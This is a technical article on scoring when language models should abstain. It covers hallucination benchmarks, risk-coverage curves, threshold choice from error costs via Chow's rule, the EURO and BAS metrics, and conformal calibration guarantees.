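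The score runs from −100 to 100. A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the correct answer is 24.8, scores zero, the same as an abstention. The running example would score 48 with the gate and 50 without it.

A model that refuses every question scores zero. Jackson and colleagues admit that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their first test, because only three scored above zero. In practice, every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version of the test could halve the penalty for errors.

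They also report a "hallucination rate", but divide the wrong answers by all responses that weren't fully correct:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The running example scores 60/460 = 13% with the gate and 250/250 = 100% without it. Any model that answers everything and gets no partial marks has a rate of 100%, whether its accuracy is 75% or 99%. Suppressing right answers also improves the score, so if the example gate withheld another 100 right answers and nothing else, its rate would fall to 60/560, or 11%. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A very small model is unlikely to answer more questions correctly than larger models, so it probably achieved this rate by declining most of the questions it couldn't answer.

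In the latest results, from the revised question set that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*), a different model leads on each score. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but since it isn't among the top three on the index, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

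Fable's published accuracy of 68% and index of 46 imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published index of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable therefore gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is better if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and Fable is better if an error does less than about half that much harm.

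In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, at 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those on v1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' results, but the rise to 54 on a harder set is still a large improvement. The index can't show how much of that improvement came from knowing more facts and how much from choosing better when to abstain.

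### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

A curve avoids having to put a value on abstention by showing every operating point of a gate. Take five answers in order of confidence, from highest to lowest, and suppose they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Lowering the threshold releases them one at a time:

| Answers released | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk | Correct minus wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
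| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.60 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and a lower curve is better. The curve doesn't always rise as coverage increases. Here, the risk falls from 33% to 25% when the fourth answer is added, because that answer is correct. At full coverage, the risk equals the model's error rate without a gate.

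All five rows describe the same model with the same confidence scores. A developer who raised the threshold from the fourth row's value to the second's could report that selective risk had dropped from 25% to zero, while F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.57 and correct minus wrong would stay at 2. The model would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the developer would only have moved along the curve. Improving a gate means lowering the curve, so that risk falls at the same coverage.

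Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six models on two scientific benchmarks and found that accuracy varied little between models, while abstaining on low-confidence cases substantially reduced selective risk. The drop shows that their confidence score carries some information, because random abstention would have left selective risk unchanged on average. It doesn't show that abstention made any of the models more capable.

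### The area under the curve

To rank many confidence methods, researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, the AURC. For a short list, this is just the average of the selective risks:

AURC = (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5 ≈ 0.197

Lower values are better. With the same three right and two wrong answers, a perfect ranking would give 0.13, and random rankings would average 0.40, the model's error rate.

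In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that the AURC puts too much weight on errors near the top of the ranking. The denominator grows as more answers are included, so an error in first place counts as one wrong out of one, then one out of two, and so on. In a list of five, that error adds (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 ≈ 0.46 to the AURC, while an error in last place adds only 0.04. The effect grows with the length of the list. Among 1,000 answers, moving an error from second place to first raises the AURC about a thousand times as much as moving one from last place to second last.

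As a result, two rankings of equal quality by AUROC can have different AURCs. Consider these orders:

- right, wrong, right, right, wrong
- right, right, wrong, wrong, right

Both orders place the correct answer above the wrong one in four of the six possible pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.67. But the AURC is 0.297 for the first order and 0.247 for the second, because the first has an error nearer the top.

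Traub and colleagues found a more serious case on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but scored worse on AURC because of a few confident errors. Several of these errors were on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. Language benchmarks have the same problem. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If a model confidently gives the true answer to a question whose answer key is incorrect, it is marked wrong, which puts an error at the top of its confidence ranking.

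Their replacement uses generalized risk, which is the number of released errors divided by all questions, including those the gate leaves unanswered. For the five answers it is 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The area under this curve is the AUGRC. Each place that an error moves up the ranking now costs the same amount. The AUGRC also follows directly from the AUROC and the model's accuracy A without a gate:

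AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × A × (1 − A) + ½ × (1 − A)²

In the five-answer example, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6 and A is 0.6. This gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Joining the five points with straight lines from zero gives the same area. (Averaging the five values, as in the AURC calculation above, gives 0.16, but the gap shrinks as the list gets longer.)

For the 1,000-question example, with an AUROC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.75, the AUGRC is 0.08. This means that 8% of the questions end in a released error, averaged over all levels of coverage. A random ranking would give 0.125 and a perfect one 0.031. The perfect ranking doesn't reach zero because the average includes coverage above 75%, where even a perfect gate has to release some wrong answers.

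Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods on five of the six image datasets that Traub and colleagues examined, so the choice of summary matters in practice. Language models may not show the same pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues still used AURC for language models in 2026. Both areas also average over settings that nobody would choose, such as a coverage of 3%. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring only part of the area when an application rules out some settings.

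### Plotting what the reader loses

Yona and colleagues plot a utility-error curve, which shows how many correct answers a gate suppresses; a risk-coverage curve doesn't show this directly. The horizontal axis is the share of all questions that end in a released error, and the vertical axis is the share of the model's correct answers that the gate keeps. The suppression rate is the distance from the curve to the top of the plot.

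Without a gate, the running example releases 25% errors and keeps all of its right answers. The example gate cuts errors to 6% and keeps 72% of the right answers. Withholding answers at random reduces errors and right answers in the same proportion, so cutting errors to 6% that way would keep only 24% of the right answers. The confidence scores account for the difference between 72% and 24% at this setting.

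This is the ROC curve with its horizontal axis rescaled, so the AUROC summarises its overall height but doesn't show where it is high. That is why the running example and the simulation by Yona and colleagues have similar AUROCs but very different suppression rates at 6% errors. When two curves cross, the better gate depends on how many errors the user will tolerate.

Both measures require knowing what the model would have answered without the gate. This is easy with a separate filter, because an evaluator can grade the withheld answers, but harder with a model that simply says "I don't know". Yona and colleagues plot the SimpleQA Verified results for 2025 with accuracy on one axis and attempted accuracy on the other. Most models attempt nearly every question, so their two scores are almost equal and they lie near the diagonal. A few models that often refuse lie far to the left, and no model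 is near the ideal corner, where both scores are high. Yona and colleagues interpret the leftward shift as the utility tax.

That reading goes a little beyond the data, because each point is a different model. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 both got about 54% of their attempted answers right, but Opus's overall accuracy was 19% and GPT-5's was 51%. Opus may have suppressed many right answers, or it may have known fewer of them, and the plot doesn't show which. The empty corner has also begun to fill, at least on a different benchmark. Leaving partial answers aside, the v1.1 scores for Gemini 4 Carbon imply an attempted accuracy of about 93% and an overall accuracy of about 59%.

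### Comparing systems at matched coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues give an example in which almost any single score misleads. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% right. For 10,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 5% | 495 | 5 | 9,500 | 4.95% | 0.05% |
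| Answers 80% | 7,200 | 800 | 2,000 | 72% | 8% |

The two models answer such different shares of the questions that neither score shows which is better at deciding when to abstain, although the first looks far safer and the second far more useful. The second model might also reach 99% if it released only its 500 most confident answers. If those contained fewer than five errors, it would beat the first model at the same coverage.

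The remedy is to compare risk at the same coverage. A model trained to abstain usually has only one operating point, so the evaluator moves the confidence gate's threshold until the gate's coverage matches the model's.

Such a trained model can have a higher selective risk than the example gate and still be clearly better at matched coverage. Suppose it answers 80% of the 1,000 questions in the running example with a risk of 12%, while the gate has a risk of 10% at 60% coverage. To reach 80%, the gate has to release half of the 400 answers it withheld. They all have the same score, so it can only pick them at random, and about 105 of the 200 would be right. The gate would then release 645 right answers and 155 wrong ones, for a risk of 19%, compared with 12% for the trained model.

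One can also match the risk and compare coverage, which is more natural when an application has a fixed limit on errors. In either case, only one of the two quantities should vary.

A lower risk at matched coverage can have two causes. The system may produce fewer wrong answers to begin with, or it may be better at withholding the ones it produces. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate them with the formula

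risk at coverage c = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the error rate of the original model without abstention. G_ans measures answering ability. It is the number of wrong answers the new system corrects minus the number of right answers it changes to wrong ones, all divided by the number of questions it answers. G_dis measures distinguishing ability as the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

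The example gate doesn't alter any answers, so G_ans is zero. At 60% coverage, G_dis is 190/400 = 0.475, and the risk is 0.25/0.60 − (0.40/0.60) × 0.475 = 0.10, as before. If the gate withheld answers at random, G_dis would be 0.25 and the risk would stay at 0.25.

In the comparison at 80% coverage, the trained model released 96 errors, 59 fewer than the gate. It could have done this without knowing any more than the original model, by withholding 154 of that model's wrong answers where the gate withheld 95. It could also have withheld answers only as well as the gate did and corrected 59 wrong ones. Only the first explanation would show that it had learned to abstain better. If the second is right, a developer could probably do as well by training for accuracy and keeping the adjustable gate.

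Matching is harder when an outside evaluator can see only the text of a model's replies. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* addresses this by pushing every model towards full coverage. Since August 2026, its prompt has told models that "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. With the new wording, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1% across the models Epoch AI retested. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, which compares the models' knowledge fairly when coverage is nearly full.

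Those scores don't measure how well a model abstains, but they could supply the missing half of such a measurement. An evaluator could give a model the same questions twice, once with a prompt that invites abstention and once with a prompt that discourages it. The questions that the model declined in the first run but answered correctly in the second would give an estimate of its suppression rate. The estimate would be rough, since changing the prompt can change the answers as well as the decision to give them.

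## Setting the threshold from the cost of a mistake

A risk-coverage curve shows every operating point that a gate offers, but which one to use depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Once someone has quantified that difference, a short calculation gives the threshold.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it has an expected payoff of

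p − k(1 − p).

Abstaining pays 0, so the system should answer when this expression is above zero. Rearranging gives p > t, where

t = k / (1 + k).

This is known as Chow's rule, after Chow's work on errors and rejections. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, k is 1 and the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold is 0.75 when k = 3, 0.9 when k = 9, and 0.99 when k = 99. Near the top of the scale, a small change in the threshold therefore reflects a large change in how much harm an error does relative to the good of a right answer.

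Abstaining may also have a downside for the user, such as the time it takes to look elsewhere. If every abstention loses c points, the threshold falls to (k − c) / (1 + k). With k = 3 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.70 instead of 0.75.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give a general formula with four payoffs, in which withholding a right answer can have a different value from withholding a wrong one:

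t = B / (A + B).

A is how much better it is to release a right answer than to withhold it, and B is how much better it is to withhold a wrong answer than to release it. With the payoffs above, A is 1 and B is k, which gives Chow's rule again. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to A, so people choose a single number, however many costs they list.

### One rule on three scales

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold in the question itself. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty is what comes out when Chow's rule is solved for k. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

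Terven and colleagues use smaller payoffs for the same purpose, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, replace the penalty with a reward for abstaining:

| Scale | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Payoffs at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 | 1, −3, 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 1 − t | −t | 0 | 0.25, −0.75, 0 |
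| Abstention reward | 1 | 0 | t | 1, 0, 0.75 |

Multiplying the first row by 1 − t gives the second, and adding t to the second gives the third. Neither step changes whether answering or abstaining has the higher expected score, so all three scales have the same threshold. The third scale is also the one used earlier to compare the usual benchmark scores by v, the value of an abstention, so v is a threshold: 0 for plain accuracy and 0.5 for correct minus wrong.

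The scale matters when someone averages results over several thresholds. At t = 0.9, the penalty for an error is 9 points on the first scale and 0.9 on the second, so the strictest thresholds affect the average far more on the first scale than on the second.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalties openly and build them into the benchmarks that developers already care about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. Adding a separate hallucination test will do little while those nine still reward guessing. Stating the penalty also lets one model adjust its caution and do well at every penalty level, while a hidden penalty will favor different models depending on its size.

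Kalai and colleagues show how scoring by accuracy alone discourages caution. They had four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two responses were consistent and abstained if they weren't. This check reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced right answers, so all four scored lower on accuracy. Under scoring with a stated threshold t, the check improves the score whenever the share of withheld answers that are right is below t.

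### Break-even in the running example

The example gate releases 540 right answers and 60 wrong ones, for a score of 540 − 60k. Answering all 1,000 questions scores 750 − 250k, and answering none scores 0.

| k | t | Answer everything | Example gate | Answer nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 500 | 480 | 0 |
| 1.105 | 0.525 | 474 | 474 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 360 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1,500 | 0 | 0 |
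| 19 | 0.95 | −4,000 | −600 | 0 |

Both policies release the same 600 answers, so their scores differ only on the other 400. Releasing those adds 210 − 190k points, so the gate lowers the score by 20 points at k = 1 and raises it by 360 at k = 3. The policies break even at k = 210/190, or about 1.105. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.525, the accuracy of the withheld answers, as did the break-even value of v.

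The 600 released answers are 90% right, so by the same reasoning, saying nothing is better than releasing them at thresholds above 0.9. The example gate is the best of these three policies for any k between 1.1 and 9.

A threshold of 0.75 applies to each answer and not to the average. Answering everything at k = 3 gives an overall accuracy of exactly 75%, which may look acceptable for a threshold of 0.75, but it scores 0 where the gate scores 360. The 600 good answers raise the average and hide 400 that aren't worth giving. A developer who lowers the threshold until the released answers are 75% right on average will therefore release too many. (Some developers do start from a limit on the average error rate, which is a different goal and needs its own method.)

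### Adding a reviewer

A doubtful answer can also go to a person who checks it. Suppose the reviewer confirms every right answer and rejects every wrong one, and each review deducts e points. The user gets nothing in place of a rejected answer, so the expected payoff of review is p − e.

Review beats abstaining when p is above e. It beats answering directly when the expected harm from an error, k(1 − p), is greater than the cost of the check, which means that p is below 1 − e/k. With k = 3 and e = 0.3, the gate now has two thresholds:

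- below 0.3, abstain;
- between 0.3 and 0.9, send the answer to the reviewer;
- above 0.9, answer directly.

The reviewer checks answers on both sides of the old threshold of 0.75. An answer with a 40% chance of being right is too risky to release but well worth checking. The middle range shrinks as e, the number of points deducted for a review, increases, and it disappears when e reaches t. At k = 3, review is never the best choice if it deducts 0.75 points or more.

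In the running example, the 400 withheld answers are right 52.5% of the time, so they should go to the reviewer. Checking them subtracts 120 points but recovers 210 right answers, which raises the score from 360 to 450. The other 600 answers are right 90% of the time, which is exactly the upper boundary, where checking and releasing give the same score.

Reviewers make mistakes. If this one approves 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the expected score from review is 0.95p − 0.3(1 − p) − 0.3. Review is then the best option over a narrower range of p, from 0.48 to 0.87, and the gain on the 400 doubtful answers drops from 90 points to about 22. A developer should therefore measure the reviewer's error rates before relying on the wider range.

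### When the confidence scores are wrong

Chow's rule compares t with the true probability of being right, but a gate has only a confidence score. If the score doesn't match that probability, a correctly derived threshold leads to wrong decisions.

The example gate assigns a confidence of 0.95 to its 600 better answers and 0.70 to the other 400, but the two groups are right only 90% and 52.5% of the time. At k = 3 this overconfidence does no damage, because the threshold of 0.75 still separates the groups. At k = 1.5 the threshold is 0.6, so the gate releases both groups and gets 375 points, when withholding the 400 weaker answers would have given 450. At k = 12 the threshold is about 0.92, so the gate releases the 600 better answers and gets −180 points, when withholding everything would have given 0.

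Underconfidence has the opposite effect. If those 600 answers had scored only 0.70 and the others lower, the gate would have suppressed every answer at k = 3 and lost the 360 points the 600 were worth.

Terven and colleagues tested both raw and recalibrated P(True) scores at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Their measure of payoff per question is

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t),

which is positive only if the released answers are right more often than t. Averaged over the two thresholds, the raw scores released 71% of the TriviaQA answers. Of these, 36% were wrong, and utility was −0.075, so always abstaining would have been better. Recalibration cut coverage to 20% and selective risk to 23%, which brought utility up to 0.024.

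At the stricter threshold, however, the recalibrated gate released only 2 of 2,000 answers. Both were right, but a gate that releases so few answers is of little use. The trained selector released 21% of the answers at the same threshold, and 89% of those were right. Many answers were therefore good enough to release, but the original score didn't separate them from the rest, even after recalibration.

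The correction also has to suit the questions the gate receives. Terven and colleagues fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, only 37% of the answers the gate released counted as right. Strict matching against the answer key made this result look worse than it was, because a partial manual review found 19 right answers among the NQ-Open responses marked wrong. Even after those 19 were re-marked as right, the better-performing selector had a slightly negative average utility on NQ-Open.

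### Scoring confidence by its decisions

Subramani and colleagues propose a measure that tests confidence scores by the decisions they produce. They call it expected utility renormalized by the oracle, or EURO. The oracle is a perfect gate, which releases every right answer and withholds every wrong one. At threshold t,

EURO(t) = [(1 − t) × right answers released + t × wrong answers withheld] / [(1 − t) × all right answers + t × all wrong answers].

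The oracle scores 1, and a gate that gets every decision wrong scores 0. A higher threshold gives more weight to catching errors and less to releasing right answers. At t = 0.75 the example gate scores 277.5/375 = 0.74, while answering everything and answering nothing both score 0.50. At t = 0.5 answering everything beats the gate, 0.75 to 0.73, the same reversal as in the points table.

Subramani and colleagues use a model that is right half the time to show why calibration error is a poor guide to such decisions. One set of confidence scores gives every answer 0.5, the model's base rate, and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, the same as an oracle's. Another gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.25, yet any threshold between 0.25 and 0.75 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

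EURO ranks them more sensibly. At t = 0.5 the 0.75/0.25 scores get a perfect 1. At t = 0.9 they get 0.9, because the gate correctly withholds all the wrong answers but also withholds all the right ones. The average over all thresholds, called AUC-EURO, is 1 for the oracle, about 0.94 for the 0.75/0.25 scores and 0.75 for the base rate. A 0.75 here therefore requires no information about individual answers.

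### ACUTE by task and risk level

Subramani and colleagues used EURO to evaluate ACUTE, a way of training probes on a model's hidden states. The version in the table below averages each layer's hidden states over the output, reduces each layer's average to 20 numbers and feeds them to a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. The table compares this version with the raw probability of the whole output and a recalibrated version of that probability. The figures are AUC-EURO, averaged over six fairly small open models. Low, medium and high risk are the bottom, middle and top thirds of the threshold range.

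| Task | Confidence score | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Raw | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | ACUTE | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| APIGen (calls to software tools) | Raw | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| | ACUTE | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| SciTLDR (summaries of papers) | Raw | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
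| | Recalibrated | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| | ACUTE | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

On MMLU the models are overconfident, so their raw scores do worst at high risk, where the gate should hold answers back. On the other two tasks the outputs are longer, which makes their raw probabilities very low. The gate then suppresses good outputs even at low risk, which is why the raw score at low risk on APIGen is only 0.28.

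ACUTE helps most on APIGen. Giving every output the same base-rate confidence would score 0.777 on that task, so recalibrating the raw probability barely improves on the base rate. ACUTE closes a little over 40% of the remaining gap to the oracle. With Gemma 3 12B, 25 graded examples were enough for ACUTE to beat the recalibrated probability fitted on 1,000.

On SciTLDR, every method scores 0.92 at high risk, including the raw probability. A summary counts as right only if it overlaps enough with a reference summary, and about 22% do. When most outputs are wrong and errors are heavily penalized, a gate that releases nothing already scores above 0.9. The score also depends heavily on the overlap cutoff. For Gemma 3 12B, the recalibrated high-risk score is 0.60 with a lenient cutoff and 0.98 with a strict one. EURO is therefore useful for comparing confidence scores on the same outputs, but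 a higher value on one task than on another is weak evidence of a better gate.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, also average over thresholds, but they use the error-penalty scale. A system with a stated confidence of s answers at every threshold up to s and abstains at higher ones. Adding up its payoffs over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives each answer a score of

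- s, if it is right;
- s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong.

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the average of a per-answer score that depends on the model's stated confidence. A right answer at 0.95 confidence earns 0.95, and a wrong one loses about 2.05. At 0.5, a wrong answer loses about 0.19. If an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model states confidence s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, so a model scores best on average by stating its confidence honestly.

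Always abstaining scores 0. The running example scores 0.44, or 0.47 after recalibration. If every answer had a confidence of 0.75, the score would be 0.40. The maximum score with these answers is the model's accuracy, 0.75, which would require confidence values that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

The basic version weights all values of t equally. Half of the weight therefore goes to cases where the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a right answer, and a tenth to cases where the penalty is more than nine times the reward. For applications where safety matters more, Wu and colleagues suggest weights of 2t or 3t², which shift the average towards strict thresholds. With 3t², DeepSeek-R1's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, falls from 0.76 to 0.60, and GPT-4o's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, falls from −5.06 to −13.61. The weights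 don't change how the three models rank on any of the benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, which newer ones have since replaced. All twelve had positive scores on MedQA (0.39 to 0.76) and negative scores on SimpleQA (from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini). A negative score means that, averaged over all thresholds, following the model's stated confidence would be worse than ignoring the model.

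BAS also separates models that score almost the same on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium both have an ECE of about 68% and almost the same area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Llama's BAS is −2.97 and Mistral's is −1.26, because Llama gives more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

Those extreme answers make the score sensitive to where confidence is capped. Wu and colleagues cap it at 0.9999 because a wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would score minus infinity. A wrong answer at that cap loses 8.2 points, whereas with a cap of 0.99 it would lose 3.6. Since stated confidence tends to bunch at the top of the scale, a different cap could noticeably change the gaps between overconfident models.

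Two simple changes improved the results on SimpleQA. Asking for three candidate answers, each with a probability, and keeping the most likely one raised Llama's score from −2.97 to −0.25. All five models tested this way improved but still scored below zero. Recalibration brought the same five models to about zero or slightly above, and about 50 graded answers were enough for GPT-oss-120B.

Llama's score of 0.024 after recalibration is still modest. The model answers about 19% of the questions correctly, and assigning a confidence of 0.19 to every answer would score roughly 0.02. Recalibration removed the harm from overconfidence, but the remaining signal was barely more useful than the model's overall accuracy.

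### What the two scores reward

EURO and BAS average the payoffs from the same rule, but on different scales. EURO's are never larger than 1, and it divides them by what the oracle would earn. In BAS the penalty for an error has no upper limit. The table applies both to a model that is right half the time:

| Confidence | ECE | AUC-EURO | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
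| 0.75 if right, 0.25 if wrong | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 for every answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | −1.31 |

The two scores agree on the first three rows and differ on the last two. A model with zero confidence never answers, and one with a constant confidence of 0.99 answers at almost every threshold. Their EURO scores are about equally bad, but the second model's BAS score is far worse because, at a threshold of 0.98, the penalty for each error is 49 times the reward for a right answer.

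EURO and BAS also account for the model's knowledge differently. Perfect confidence always scores 1 on EURO, but on BAS it scores 0.9 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.2 for one that is right 20% of the time. So EURO is better suited to choosing among confidence scores for one model, and BAS to comparing whole systems, provided that severe overconfidence is the main worry.

AUC-EURO and BAS are both closer to the Brier score than the two papers suggest. For a model that is right half the time, AUC-EURO is 1 minus the Brier score. Weighting BAS by 2(1 − t), which favours lenient thresholds, gives accuracy minus the Brier score. The Brier score follows from Wu and colleagues' own formula with different weights, although they list it as having no basis in decision theory. Choosing among the three scores largely means deciding how much strict thresholds should count.

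Someone who already knows k for a single application doesn't need these averages, because the points scored at that k are easier to interpret and more relevant.

### Who should choose the costs

Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive value of k fits that ranking, so the guidance allows almost any threshold. The harm from an error also varies within a single application. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than getting an elevator's capacity limit wrong, and that overstating the limit on a sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. A single k averages over these differences. A gate could instead use a higher k for more dangerous kinds of question.

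*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that benchmarks shouldn't try to match their penalties to real harms. Those harms depend on the problem, the application and the users, so developers would never agree on them. A stated threshold makes the grading fair even if the number is arbitrary. This argument works well for benchmarks, which can test a model at several thresholds to see whether it adjusts, but it doesn't help with a deployed system, where each error harms particular people.

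The company that runs a system usually sets its threshold, but a mistake can matter more or less to the company than to its users. The company may set k too high because it fears embarrassing errors, and so withhold answers users would have wanted, or set it too low because it competes on helpfulness. The people who act on the answers are better placed to judge, even if they don't know Chow's rule. An operator can ask them how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one, and use that number as k. If they can't say, the operator can set a maximum error rate instead.

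A rough estimate of k is often good enough. A clinic that puts k at 3 and another that puts it at 6 should both use the example gate as it is, because at both values it does better than answering everything or answering nothing. Gates with finer confidence scores have more settings to choose from, but a small mistake in the threshold still does little harm, because it changes the decision only for answers close to the threshold, where answering and abstaining are worth nearly the same.

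## Thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee

An operator who can't quantify the harm of mistakes can set a maximum error rate and look for a threshold that meets it. Choosing one that did well on a few hundred graded answers isn't quite enough, because a lenient threshold can look safe on a lucky sample. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that account for this sampling error and produce a threshold with a guaranteed maximum error rate on new questions, whatever model and confidence score the gate uses. The guarantee covers only errors, so a gate can meet it while suppressing most of the model's correct answers.

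### Split conformal calibration

The usual version is split conformal calibration. The developer sets aside some graded cases that played no part in building the gate. With 99 cases and an error target of 10%, the steps are:

1. For each case, find the lowest threshold at which the gate makes no error. If the answer is right, any threshold will do, so the case scores 0. If it is wrong, the threshold has to be just above the answer's confidence.
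2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the 90th smallest as the gate's threshold.

In general, with n cases and an error target α, the developer takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

This works because a new question's score, if the question comes from the same source as the others, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. In 90 of those places the score is no higher than the threshold, so the gate makes no error on the question. The chance of an error is therefore 10%. The formula also sets a minimum number of cases, which is 9 for a 10% target and 99 for a 1% target.

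The argument assumes that the 99 cases and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same distribution of questions satisfy this. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, and the model doesn't have to be good. But the guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions.

The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For about 95% of sets of 99 cases, the true share of questions with an error will be between 5% and 17%. With 999 cases, the range narrows to 8% to 12%.

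### Three meanings of "a 10% error rate"

In the running example, 75% of the questions score 0 because the model's answer is right. Another 19% have a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.70, and 6% have one at 0.95. The 90th of 99 sorted scores will usually fall in the 0.70 group, so the threshold ends up just above 0.70. This reproduces the example gate, which releases 600 answers, 60 of them wrong. Whether the gate keeps to 10% depends on which promise the operator had in mind:

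| Promise | What it limits | Example gate |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | wrong answers as a share of all questions | 60/1,000 = 6% |
| Selective | wrong answers as a share of released answers | 60/600 = 10% |
| Group-conditional | the error rate within each group | 5% and 20% |

The last row shows a hypothetical case where 400 of the released answers are about famous people, with 20 errors, and 200 are about obscure people, with 40 errors. The overall selective risk is 10%, but 20% of the released answers about obscure people are wrong.

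Split conformal calibration provides only the marginal guarantee. If ties in the confidence scores were broken (at random, say), the gate would release about 84 of the 400 weaker answers, for a total of 684, and reach its limit of 100 errors. Errors would then be 10% of all questions but nearly 15% of the answers that users see. Even a gate that withheld 60% of the answers at random would meet the marginal guarantee.

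The selective promise needs a different procedure, which Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use as their baseline in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the errors among the calibration answers that would be released and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate at, say, 95% confidence. The gate uses the most lenient threshold whose upper limit is within the target.

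If m released answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which first falls below 10% at m = 29. With fewer than 29 released answers, the developer can't guarantee an error rate below 10%, even if every answer is correct. With 600 released answers, the developer can allow up to 47 errors. The example gate would fail because it has 60 errors, which puts its upper limit at about 12%.

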